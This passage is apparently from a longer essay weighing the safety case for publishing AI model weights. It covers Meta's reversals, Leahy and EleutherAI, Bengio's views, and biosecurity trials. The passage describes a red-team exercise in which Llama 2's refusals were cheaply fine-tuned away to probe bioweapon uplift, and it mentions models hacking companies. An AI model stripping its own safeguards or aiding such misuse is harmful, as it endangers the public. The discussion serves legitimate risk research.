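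Safety concerns are a weaker explanation for what Meta did next. Within six months of that report, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a later version of the same model. Meta wrote that this version had received extra safety training and had met the thresholds in its risk framework. But other people can remove such training by fine-tuning the model, and on the day of the release PyTorch, a software project that Meta started, announced tools for fine-tuning it.

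In its announcement, Meta did not mention trying to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The weights were already public, but Meta promised a full evaluation report only "soon". It also did not explain what had happened to the biological risk that Wang described. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the company reduced that risk or closer testing showed it to be smaller than it looked.

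By August 2026 Zuckerberg had largely returned to his safety argument of 2024. In his letter he wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than about any specific risk that others raised (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He reasoned that no computer system would be safe if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, but that if everyone had one, people would use them to repair every system.

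He was less sure about biology. He wrote that there were few precedents for judging how likely an attack was, and that developers should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Adjusting could work for a hosted model, but would come too late for weights Meta had already published.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) collected replies to the letter. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but thought only Meta would gain if everyone used its models.

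### Llama 4 and the new team

Reporters and former staff have given Llama 4 more weight than Meta has in explaining the move. The two Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 had a middling reception. Meta never released the largest, Behemoth, which SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* calls an "epic fail". Meta blamed reports of uneven quality on software faults during the launch.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account to the Financial Times in January 2026. He said the team had fudged the results slightly by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was well placed to know, but by then he had left to start his own company and was openly critical of Wang.

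Llama 4's disappointing performance better explains why Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team than why the new team closed its models, because a company loses little by giving away a weak model. It may still have contributed indirectly to the decision to close them. Zuckerberg's 2024 plan depended on developers adopting Llama as a standard, and a disappointing model gave them less reason to.

The timing is consistent with the change of leadership having contributed to the shift. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Wang and other senior members of the new laboratory had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Zuckerberg's more cautious letter followed about two weeks later. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* also links the new team to models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for.

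Meta finished Muse Spark in April 2026 and put it into its apps without releasing the weights. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggested a more innocent reason for the pause, that the lab had little to publish while it was rebuilding, but that doesn't explain why Meta withheld the weights of a finished model.

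### Competition and revenue

Meta's business changed more clearly than the evidence about danger did. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not depend on selling access to models. By October 2026, Meta was selling access to its best models, and free copies of them would have competed with its own products.

He had also revised his view of what a lead is worth. In 2024 he thought that opening a model gave away no great advantage, but in August 2026 he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against government rules that would delay American releases, but the same reasoning favours keeping a new model closed for its first few months. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching it. That delay is close to the two months he mentioned, but this may be a coincidence. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that only five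 days after the launch, Meta had committed itself to publishing the weights.

Rivals had built on Llama. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek published two models made by fine-tuning Llama on the output of its own R1. Zuckerberg did not treat such borrowing as an abuse. In his August 2026 letter he defended distillation and wrote that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. The American government was then promising to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Zuckerberg's principle also suits a company trying to catch up. His worry in 2025 about helping competitors looks more like ordinary commercial caution than a grievance about Llama.

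His other remark to investors, about size, has not held up well. Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1, yet Meta advertises that it runs on two desktop computers. It is fast enough on them because it uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time.

Commercial interest can explain openness too. Patience sees Meta's open models as a way to reach people through hardware Meta does not control, such as personal computers. Commercial interest covers more than the other explanations do, because it fits a closed flagship, an older model opened after a delay, and a licence that reserves some commercial uses. Safety is also a plausible reason for the April 2026 decision, and Meta may well have had both motives. A business that builds on Muse Wonder now depends on Meta, much as Meta once complained that it depended on Apple.

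### Whether Meta regrets any Llama release

Neither Zuckerberg's letters of 2025 and 2026 nor the announcement of Muse Spark Open describes a Llama release as a mistake. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, which counts the words in the 2026 letter, finds that the name Llama does not appear. Wang's remark that the approach "no longer" fits the most advanced models comes closest to an admission, but the approach may have suited earlier models. Meta's excuses for Llama 4 concerned the model's quality. Meta also did not disown the release of Llama 2 after claims in 2023 that it could help people make biological weapons.

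Meta's position therefore differs from that of Sutskever, who said outright that OpenAI had been wrong. A developer can change its policy for future models and still stand by every past release. For example, someone who thinks Muse Spark is more likely to cause serious harm than Llama 3.1 can support keeping Muse Spark closed and still think Meta was right to release Llama 3.1 openly.

Meta's silence about whether the Llama releases were a mistake is only weak evidence that they were right. The company cannot recall the weights, so admitting a mistake would bring it blame and no practical benefit.

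In August 2026 Zuckerberg criticised how developers make release decisions, writing that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He did not say whether directors with these powers would have stopped the release of any version of Llama, and he acknowledged that he still controls Meta.

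## Advocates of open release who turned against it: Connor Leahy and Yoshua Bengio

Connor Leahy and Yoshua Bengio had no leading model to sell when they changed their minds about open release, so commercial interest explains their reversals less than it explains Meta's or OpenAI's. In June 2019 Leahy, then a student, promised to publish a copy of GPT-2, but withdrew the promise a week later. Thirteen months later he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published larger models than the one he had held back. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, had long supported open source. Since 2023 he has argued that the most dangerous future models should stay closed, though he still sees benefits in publishing weaker ones.

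### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Leahy published an essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, about his plan to release a model the size of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. In a technical companion piece, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would release it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He was studying at the Technical University of Munich and had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google gave him most of his computing time for free. He had already published a smaller model that was slightly larger than OpenAI's May release and was the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

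Leahy argued for publishing partly because the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation. In his first essay, he asked readers to argue him out of the plan. That essay was 11,000 words long, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that quotes at length from his next essay, which has the same title.

A week later, Leahy announced that he would keep the model to himself. Many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him had supported the release. He had also talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy also learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested. He still "wasn't really convinced to not release".

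Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit MIRI did convince Leahy, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris said that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Those norms could develop only if researchers could delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers, even when the worry later proved wrong. Leahy still stood by most of his first essay.

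He heard the argument in a conversation and gave the argument itself as his reason. Nothing he had learned made his model look more dangerous, and OpenAI had helped him find out that it was much weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum*, a note he published with the decision, he compared the two models on three standard collections of text. The scores are perplexities, which roughly measure how many words a model treats as likely at each step, so lower is better.

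| Test text | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had let his training and test data mix and had produced his sample texts with a version about halfway through training. He now doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. He still worried that someone could start from his copy, correct its faults and get a strong model with less computing.

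One commenter on LessWrong suspected that Leahy decided against release because prestigious people had treated him with respect, and because the failure of his copy made refusing on principle the more flattering choice. The post's author replied that Leahy had spent an hour with OpenAI's staff, the most prestigious of these people, without changing his decision. That is a fair reply, but the commenter was right that Leahy had little to lose by withholding a failed copy. Leahy himself called the decision mostly symbolic, and it doesn't show whether he would have withheld a copy that worked.

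The argument about norms doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, so it gives developers no basis for deciding when to stop waiting. It also works only if other people cooperate, and in August Gokaslan and colleagues published their full-size copy, with a web page where anyone could generate text from it. Lawfare reports that Leahy held back to help create norms for responsible release, and that another developer, the start-up AI21 Labs, also showed some restraint. AI21 Labs published a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because GPT-2 and Grover models of that size were already public. But the company was reasoning about marginal risk, and might have done the same without any new norm.

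### EleutherAI's case for release

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but did not release the weights. That July, according to EleutherAI, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started an online chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 openly. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, then a 20-billion-parameter model in early 2022 that was about 13 times the size of the one Leahy had withheld.

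InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy posted a justification on the group's blog. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three reasons:

- **Safety research.** Researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted researchers to use the time before more dangerous ones arrived.
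- **Futility.** EleutherAI thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". It named six other large models that companies and institutes had already built. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of people and organisations to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.
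- **Misplaced blame.** Language models were only the latest tool for misleading the public. The group compared them to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with without banning it. In its view, companies that put a model behind a paid API could claim a contribution to safety at almost no cost to themselves.

These reasons combine arguments with an observation about what GPT-3 had and had not done. A year with little apparent harm from GPT-3 was weak evidence of what would happen once anyone could download and alter such a model, because OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers and could cut off anyone who abused it.

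The futility argument is better, but EleutherAI's percentages were guesses, and the argument works only if the worst offenders are governments or rich criminal groups that can train their own models. Publishing a model gives those groups little, but it gives a great deal to someone who couldn't build one and could do serious harm with it.

The reasoning also fits poorly with Leahy's position in 2019. He had wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns, and EleutherAI was now undoing another developer's decision to withhold a model. The post doesn't mention his earlier change of mind. The two positions are compatible if he wanted researchers to think carefully before releasing a model, since the group wrote that it had discussed the risks at length. But OpenAI had also thought about GPT-3 before deciding to withhold it.

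EleutherAI did say it would not publish a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than a thousand times the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. A limit that high would not have prevented any release, but the reasoning behind it implies that the case for release holds only while people have a good idea of what the largest models can do. Someone could therefore have agreed with the whole post in 2021 and opposed open release a few years later.

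### What Stella Biderman concluded

Stella Biderman, who became one of EleutherAI's leaders, has continued to see the same history as a case for openness. In a statement published on the US Senate's website, Biderman says that the founders thought withholding models like GPT-3 had stifled research into the models' capabilities, limitations and biases, and that the group trained its own models to solve that problem. Three of them were each the world's largest open language model at release. *EleutherAI* (2022), a retrospective Biderman co-wrote, ends its introduction with the hope that the group's experience will move others towards "more openness and transparency".

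Safety is part of this case as well. The founders had feared that companies would hide the dangers of large models, and the organisation still lists research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) among its aims. It also wants to ensure that more than a handful of companies can study such models.

Although Bengio turned against open release, he said in a 2025 talk that his own group was using the leading open models for safety research, which supports Biderman's view that open weights are valuable to researchers. But experience with models of up to 20 billion parameters can't show that publishing much more capable ones is safe. Biderman's conclusion is well founded as a claim about what research loses when developers withhold weights, but weaker as a general rule for release.

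### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio says he knew the arguments about AI risk from books and conversations but had not taken them seriously. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he considered the objection that nobody can usefully regulate superhuman AI before it exists. "I used to think exactly like this," he wrote. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had since led him to shorten his forecast for when such systems would arrive from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

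Bengio also gives a more personal reason. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he says he began to take the danger seriously when he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He says he was motivated by love, not fear. This concern went against his earlier belief that scientific advances are always good, and in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he was questioning whether his work still matched his values.

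A new capability prompted Bengio's change of mind, and his feelings for his family made him act on arguments he had known for years. His evidence was better than Leahy's in one respect, because he had watched systems do things he had expected to be decades away. But that evidence was about the speed of progress. ChatGPT and GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers, so he could not have learned from them what people do with open weights. To oppose open release, he also needed the argument that a technology's danger depends on how many people can use it as well as on its power.

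The 2023 post contains a rough formula for this. The chance of catastrophe is about

*P*ᴀ × (1 − (1 − *P*ʙ) × (1 − *P*ᴄ)) × (1 − *P*ᴅ),

if society makes no relevant changes to its rules. The four probabilities are:

- *P*ᴀ, that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford
- *P*ʙ, that someone then deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal
- *P*ᴄ, that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself
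- *P*ᴅ, that existing defences protect everyone anyway

Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost the same factor. This is right if misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have access and each has a one in 10 million chance of setting off *B* or *C*. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%, and limiting access to a thousand people lowers it to 0.01%. If each person's chance is instead one in 100,000, somebody among the million is almost certain to do it, and the same restriction lowers the chance to about 1%, only a hundredfold reduction.

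Either result would be a large gain. But the calculation depends on the thousand people who keep access being no more dangerous than anyone else. People who fear concentrated power think the few who control a superhuman AI might be more dangerous.

### Which models Bengio would keep closed

Bengio has never called for developers to close every model.

| Date | Models whose open release worried him | What he valued in openness |
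|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Large general-purpose systems that people could use as weapons | Sharing results and code where this does not endanger the public |
| July 2024 | Future systems, especially at human level or beyond | Safety research at universities |
| April 2025 | Very powerful models, which nobody had yet released | Faster research, and some sharing of power |
| April 2026 | Models good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Transparency and democratic benefits |

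Bengio's most detailed statement is *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024. He accepted that publishing models might at that time help safety more than harm it, because the models helped academics and did not yet seem capable of catastrophe. He found it painful to ask whether sharing knowledge is always good, and compared the weights of a human-level AI to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that closed models have weaknesses too, but that open ones are easier to attack and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

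He also explained that a treaty controlling AI training would fail if others obtained the models' weights. Training the strongest models takes advanced chips, which governments might be able to monitor because only a few companies make them. Fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and doesn't need such chips.

Some critics reply that good people with powerful AI would outnumber the bad and defeat them. Bengio answers that outnumbering attackers doesn't help if attack is easier than defence. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders would start looking for a cure only after people fell ill. He gives no estimate of how likely such an attack is.

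His evidence about existing models was weaker. He called it a red flag that, in a study at the Swiss university EPFL, GPT-4 had been more persuasive than ordinary people when it had information from a person's Facebook page. GPT-4 is a closed model, so the result bears on open weights only if fine-tuning could make an open model at least as persuasive.

In 2025 Bengio argued about when to withhold models and also worked on making open ones safer. That September, according to FAR.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio*, he and his co-authors listed 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models and argued that progress would also require open research methods and safety tests. A month later, in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) described AI development that companies keep private as a serious threat to society. He was asking for more openness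 about what developers do, which is compatible with keeping some weights closed.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio had become more optimistic, three years after feeling "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem. By then he had founded a nonprofit to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and predict harm without pursuing goals of its own. But he still worried about open weights. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports his April warning that increasingly capable Chinese open models could eventually be more dangerous than Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability that the company had shared with only a few organisations. Users could strip out the open models' safeguards, leaving little to stop criminals.

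Later events made this more plausible without confirming it. In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a rush of critical software flaws signalled that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. But defenders often find disclosed flaws in time, and the number of disclosures doesn't show how many attackers relied on open models.

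Bengio's statements from 2023 to 2026 fit one conditional position. He would allow open release while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and oppose it afterwards, and by 2026 he thought that point was close for hacking. Sutskever had reasoned similarly at Stanford in 2023. Bengio went further by saying that democratically chosen governments, not the heads of companies, should decide where the limit is.

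### The objection about concentrated power

Keeping a model's weights closed leaves them with whoever trained it. Jeremy Howard, who had written about the GPT-2 dispute in 2019, objected to this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that restrictions would not stop groups rich enough to train their own models or ruthless enough to steal one, so only those groups would have humanity's most powerful technology. He warned that they might become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

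By 2026, people who accepted the dangers were also making the objection. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that advanced AI could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, but still objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on the best models. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with the companies, rather than openness at all costs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", since people can truly own an AI only if they have its weights. By then, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had signed a letter supporting open weights.

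Leahy himself made the same objection while at EleutherAI. He told VentureBeat that cheap models like GPT-3 were inevitable, and that the group could do the most good by giving academics access "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". In 2019 he had been reassured to find OpenAI's researchers open, friendly and much like himself. That was a reason to trust those researchers, but it didn't address the concern about companies, whose staff and incentives change.

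Bengio agrees with much of the objection. In his 2025 talk he described a future in which a couple of countries and a few companies use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, and called this a kind of existential risk for liberal democracies. But he disputes that open weights would prevent it. He argues that altering a model takes expertise, and that because few organisations will be able to afford to train the best models, those that can will have immense power whether or not they release the weights. Meta's record supports him, because the public had Meta's best model only while Meta chose to publish it.

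He proposes instead that governments require those organisations to give outsiders a say in their decisions and to disclose what their models can do. Trustworthy researchers could examine a model's code under technical controls that stopped them from taking a copy away. In 2023 he had gone further and suggested that neutral international bodies should develop the most powerful systems.

This would answer the objection if such institutions existed. Supervised inspection would also allow some of the independent research that EleutherAI wanted, though someone would have to decide who counts as trustworthy, and an unknown undergraduate like the Leahy of 2019 might not have qualified. Without the institutions, closing the weights leaves the developer in charge. When Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos, Bengio told Nolan that it made no sense to leave such decisions, which affect everyone's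 infrastructure, to "private individuals", and he called for a regulator similar to the American Food and Drug Administration.

He also wanted an agreement with China, whose leading models he put about six months behind America's. His policy depends on such an agreement, because if Chinese developers keep publishing strong models, American companies that withhold theirs will delay the danger by only a few months. EleutherAI made a similar argument in 2021 when it called efforts to withhold models futile. Bengio thinks governments could still agree to stop, because none of them would be safe from an AI that nobody controls.

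## The 2023 warnings about open weights and biological weapons, and what followed

Many people who wanted limits on open weights in 2023 gave biological weapons as a reason. That October, nine researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the nonprofit SecureBio published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023). They warned that publishing the weights of more capable models would let many more people acquire viruses that could start a pandemic.

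Critics objected that the study had no comparison group. One author agreed but stood by the warning. Later trials, which had comparison groups, found little benefit to novices in a laboratory from models up to mid-2025, but much more in work done on a computer.

### The exercise with Llama 2

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. Within two days, other people had published a version of its smallest model that no longer refused requests. Gopal and colleagues compared two copies of the largest model (70 billion parameters), called Base and Spicy. Base was the chat model as Meta had trained it. Outside developers had fine-tuned Spicy to answer without refusing, and the researchers trained it further on published virology papers.

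Seventeen people from the Boston area took part, some with no background in biology and others studying it at graduate level. Each played a terrorist who was open about being one. They had one to three hours to find out from the two models how someone might obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and they could also search the web. The researchers chose this virus because people today have some immunity to it, so it would probably not spread if released.

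Gopal and colleagues deliberately had participants make blatant requests. The researchers wanted to imitate a future model with safeguards that would reliably refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. Llama 2 reliably refused only blatant requests, so they used these to represent all harmful requests.

The Base model almost always refused, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Nobody collected all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one person came close. Several concluded that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Both models invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of time.

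The researchers, who already knew the answers, could get Spicy to supply whatever the participants had missed. They estimated that it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A novice would find that condition hard to meet, because they need the model for the same knowledge that would reveal its mistakes.

The study's best-supported finding is that the fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train the model would cost $3 million to $6 million.

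The exercise could not show whether Llama 2 helped people more than a search engine would have, because every participant had both models and the web. It measured only the effect of removing a model's refusals.

### The claim about future models

Gopal and colleagues wrote that free access to the models of 2023 "arguably" did not yet do more harm than good, but that free access to future models would.

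They reasoned that models would become more accurate, that a good enough one could tutor a novice through a dangerous project, and that anyone could cheaply remove the refusals from published weights. Publishing such a model would therefore spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developer had trained it to refuse. The exercise gave good evidence that refusals are easy to remove. The other claims were forecasts, which a comparison group would not have tested.

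Many readers nevertheless took the study to mean that Llama 2 had already made bioterrorism easier. The researchers were partly responsible, because they wrote that "current - and especially future" models could help people judge quickly whether an idea would work. Their conclusion in the abstract of the first version was also about "advanced foundation models", which could easily include Llama 2. They changed this to "future, more capable foundation models" in the revised version.

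They wanted lawmakers to pass a liability law rather than a ban. Any developer that published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for catastrophic damage above a set threshold, no matter who caused it. Developers would have to buy insurance, and insurers would charge less for models with little biological ability. Under such a law, the cost of publishing Llama 2 would have depended on how dangerous insurers thought it was.

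### The objection about search engines

Within weeks, a critic published a long essay about this research on the forum LessWrong. The main target was a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish. The critic followed up its references on biological risk and applied two tests to them:

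- **Substitution.** Does the model provide information that people could not easily find on the internet or in a textbook?
- **The real obstacle.** Is missing information what stops people from making a biological weapon, or is it something else, such as practical skill or access to materials?

None of the studies showed that a model passed even the first test. Several references led back to a single classroom exercise at MIT, in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics, again without a comparison group. The critic wrote that the study by Gopal and colleagues also lacked one. To show why a comparison group mattered, the critic imagined a world in which web search was invented only in 2020. Researchers there could give students a search engine, watch them find alarming facts about viruses, and call for limits on search engines.

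*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post sharing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that academic research had not shown a strong effect from existing models and that policy papers were overconfident. It also called for better-designed experiments on future models. One commenter thought the substitution test was too strict, because making public information slightly easier to get can still matter.

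The critic was right about the evidence but less fair to the policy paper, which said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. The critic later admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but still objected that the paper described distant dangers and recommended action soon.

The essay also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research, including the work by Gopal and colleagues, and suggested that the foundation might have been paying for a conclusion it already wanted. A shared funder is a good reason to examine the studies closely, but the missing comparison group would have been a flaw no matter who funded them.

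### What the authors conceded

One of the nine authors, speaking only for themselves, replied that a group using only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered including one but decided against it. The author accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, and that the team had explained some of its reasoning badly.

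In the reply, the author did not concede the point about future models, and compared a good language model to a cheap expert who, unlike a search engine, can explain a difficult subject and help when an experiment fails. The author suggested that anyone confident that such models would never help with biological weapons should be willing to bet that the models would have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years. A co-author thought Llama 2 probably did help more than a search engine, but was quite uncertain and said this was not the study's main claim.

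The comparison with drug research is a good argument, since much of the same knowledge applies to both drugs and biological weapons. But for the same reason, closing the weights would remove only part of the help a novice could get. As the critic pointed out, most of the questions a novice would ask in a laboratory are innocent, and a closed model would answer them too, although its developer could still cut off a suspicious user.

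### The first trials with a comparison group

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published the kind of trial the critic had asked for. RAND divided 45 people into small teams and gave them seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Specialists graded the plans and found no significant difference between those made with a language model and those made without one.

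OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks about creating a biological threat. All had the internet, and half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only biologists received a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse harmful questions, so both that version and their training may have contributed to their larger gain.

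In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed these trials and concluded that the language models then available did not pose an immediate risk. They stressed that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires skill, equipment and materials. They did not rule out danger from later models. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, but their conclusion was consistent with the published results.

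Neither trial ruled out that the models helped, because a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect. Kevin Esvelt, the 2023 study's senior author, later pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that the two groups performed equally well. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that the models of 2023 had transformed what an amateur could plan. They also make it unlikely that publishing Llama 2 added much danger, since Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

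### The laboratory trial of 2025

A written plan does not show whether someone could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus.

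The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, which makes the trial more relevant to open models, whose users can also remove safeguards. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Statistically significant? |
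|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | No, but close |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Yes |

The percentages in the first row represent four people who completed the core tasks with AI and five who completed them without it. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large difference. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI and five without it, the result would not have been statistically significant.

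After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The participants' views suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and novices had trouble getting good answers from them.

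The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not dramatically help novices. It is less reassuring about later models, or about people with some training, who can ask better questions and notice errors. The laboratory was also free and fully stocked, so the trial did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to set one up.

### Evidence that models help more

The results differ for work done on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report another 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological questions and analysis as novices with only the internet. On a test of specialised laboratory problems in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI increases what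 people can do, but mainly in digital tasks, because practical skill is still a substantial barrier in the laboratory.

Experts also seem to benefit from AI. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange recorded in January 2026, said that biologists with doctorates in Anthropic's trials got meaningfully better at weapons-related tasks with AI, and that the effect grew with each generation of models. In a trial Anthropic published later that year, experts with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on a weapons-related planning task, compared with 0.37 for experts with only the internet. The difference was large and statistically significant, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

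These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because they concern other tasks and often more experienced people. But they count against the 2023 critic's expectation that language models would speed up laboratory work in a generic way, as spreadsheets do. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues could cite AI agents that beat the typical expert at several biological design tasks, and new proteins designed by Claude that worked when researchers tested them.

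How much this matters depends on how hard the practical work is. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, argues that safety assessments exaggerate the need for hands-on experience. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone, but one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. Making explosives is also different from working with viruses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its biological attacks still failed.

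The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same figure. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 people have the skills to make an influenza virus to show how accessible the technology had become, while Peppin and colleagues cited an estimate of 30,000 to show how few people could do it. If 30,000 is about right, how much AI helps novices may matter less than whether it helps people who already nearly have these skills.

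### Developers' thresholds

Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for models that reach specified levels of dangerous ability. In mid-2023, it said that models could already slightly help someone trying to misuse biology, and that the effect would probably be large within two or three years.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. According to Ryan Greenblatt's essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the company could not rule out that the model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. That July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way.

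These decisions are some, but limited, evidence that the warning about later models was right. The companies had test results that outsiders lacked, and they had some reason not to exaggerate the risk, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users. But a developer that sells closed models also benefits from a reputation for caution, and "could not rule out" is a weaker claim than a finding that the model does help. Anthropic was also judging its own forecast. The laboratory trial took place two years after that forecast and included Anthropic's models, and it did not find a large effect on novices.

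Anthropic could release Opus 4 without knowing exactly how dangerous it was because it could filter requests and block users. OpenAI could not rely on such controls for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so it fine-tuned the model for harmful uses and tested the result.

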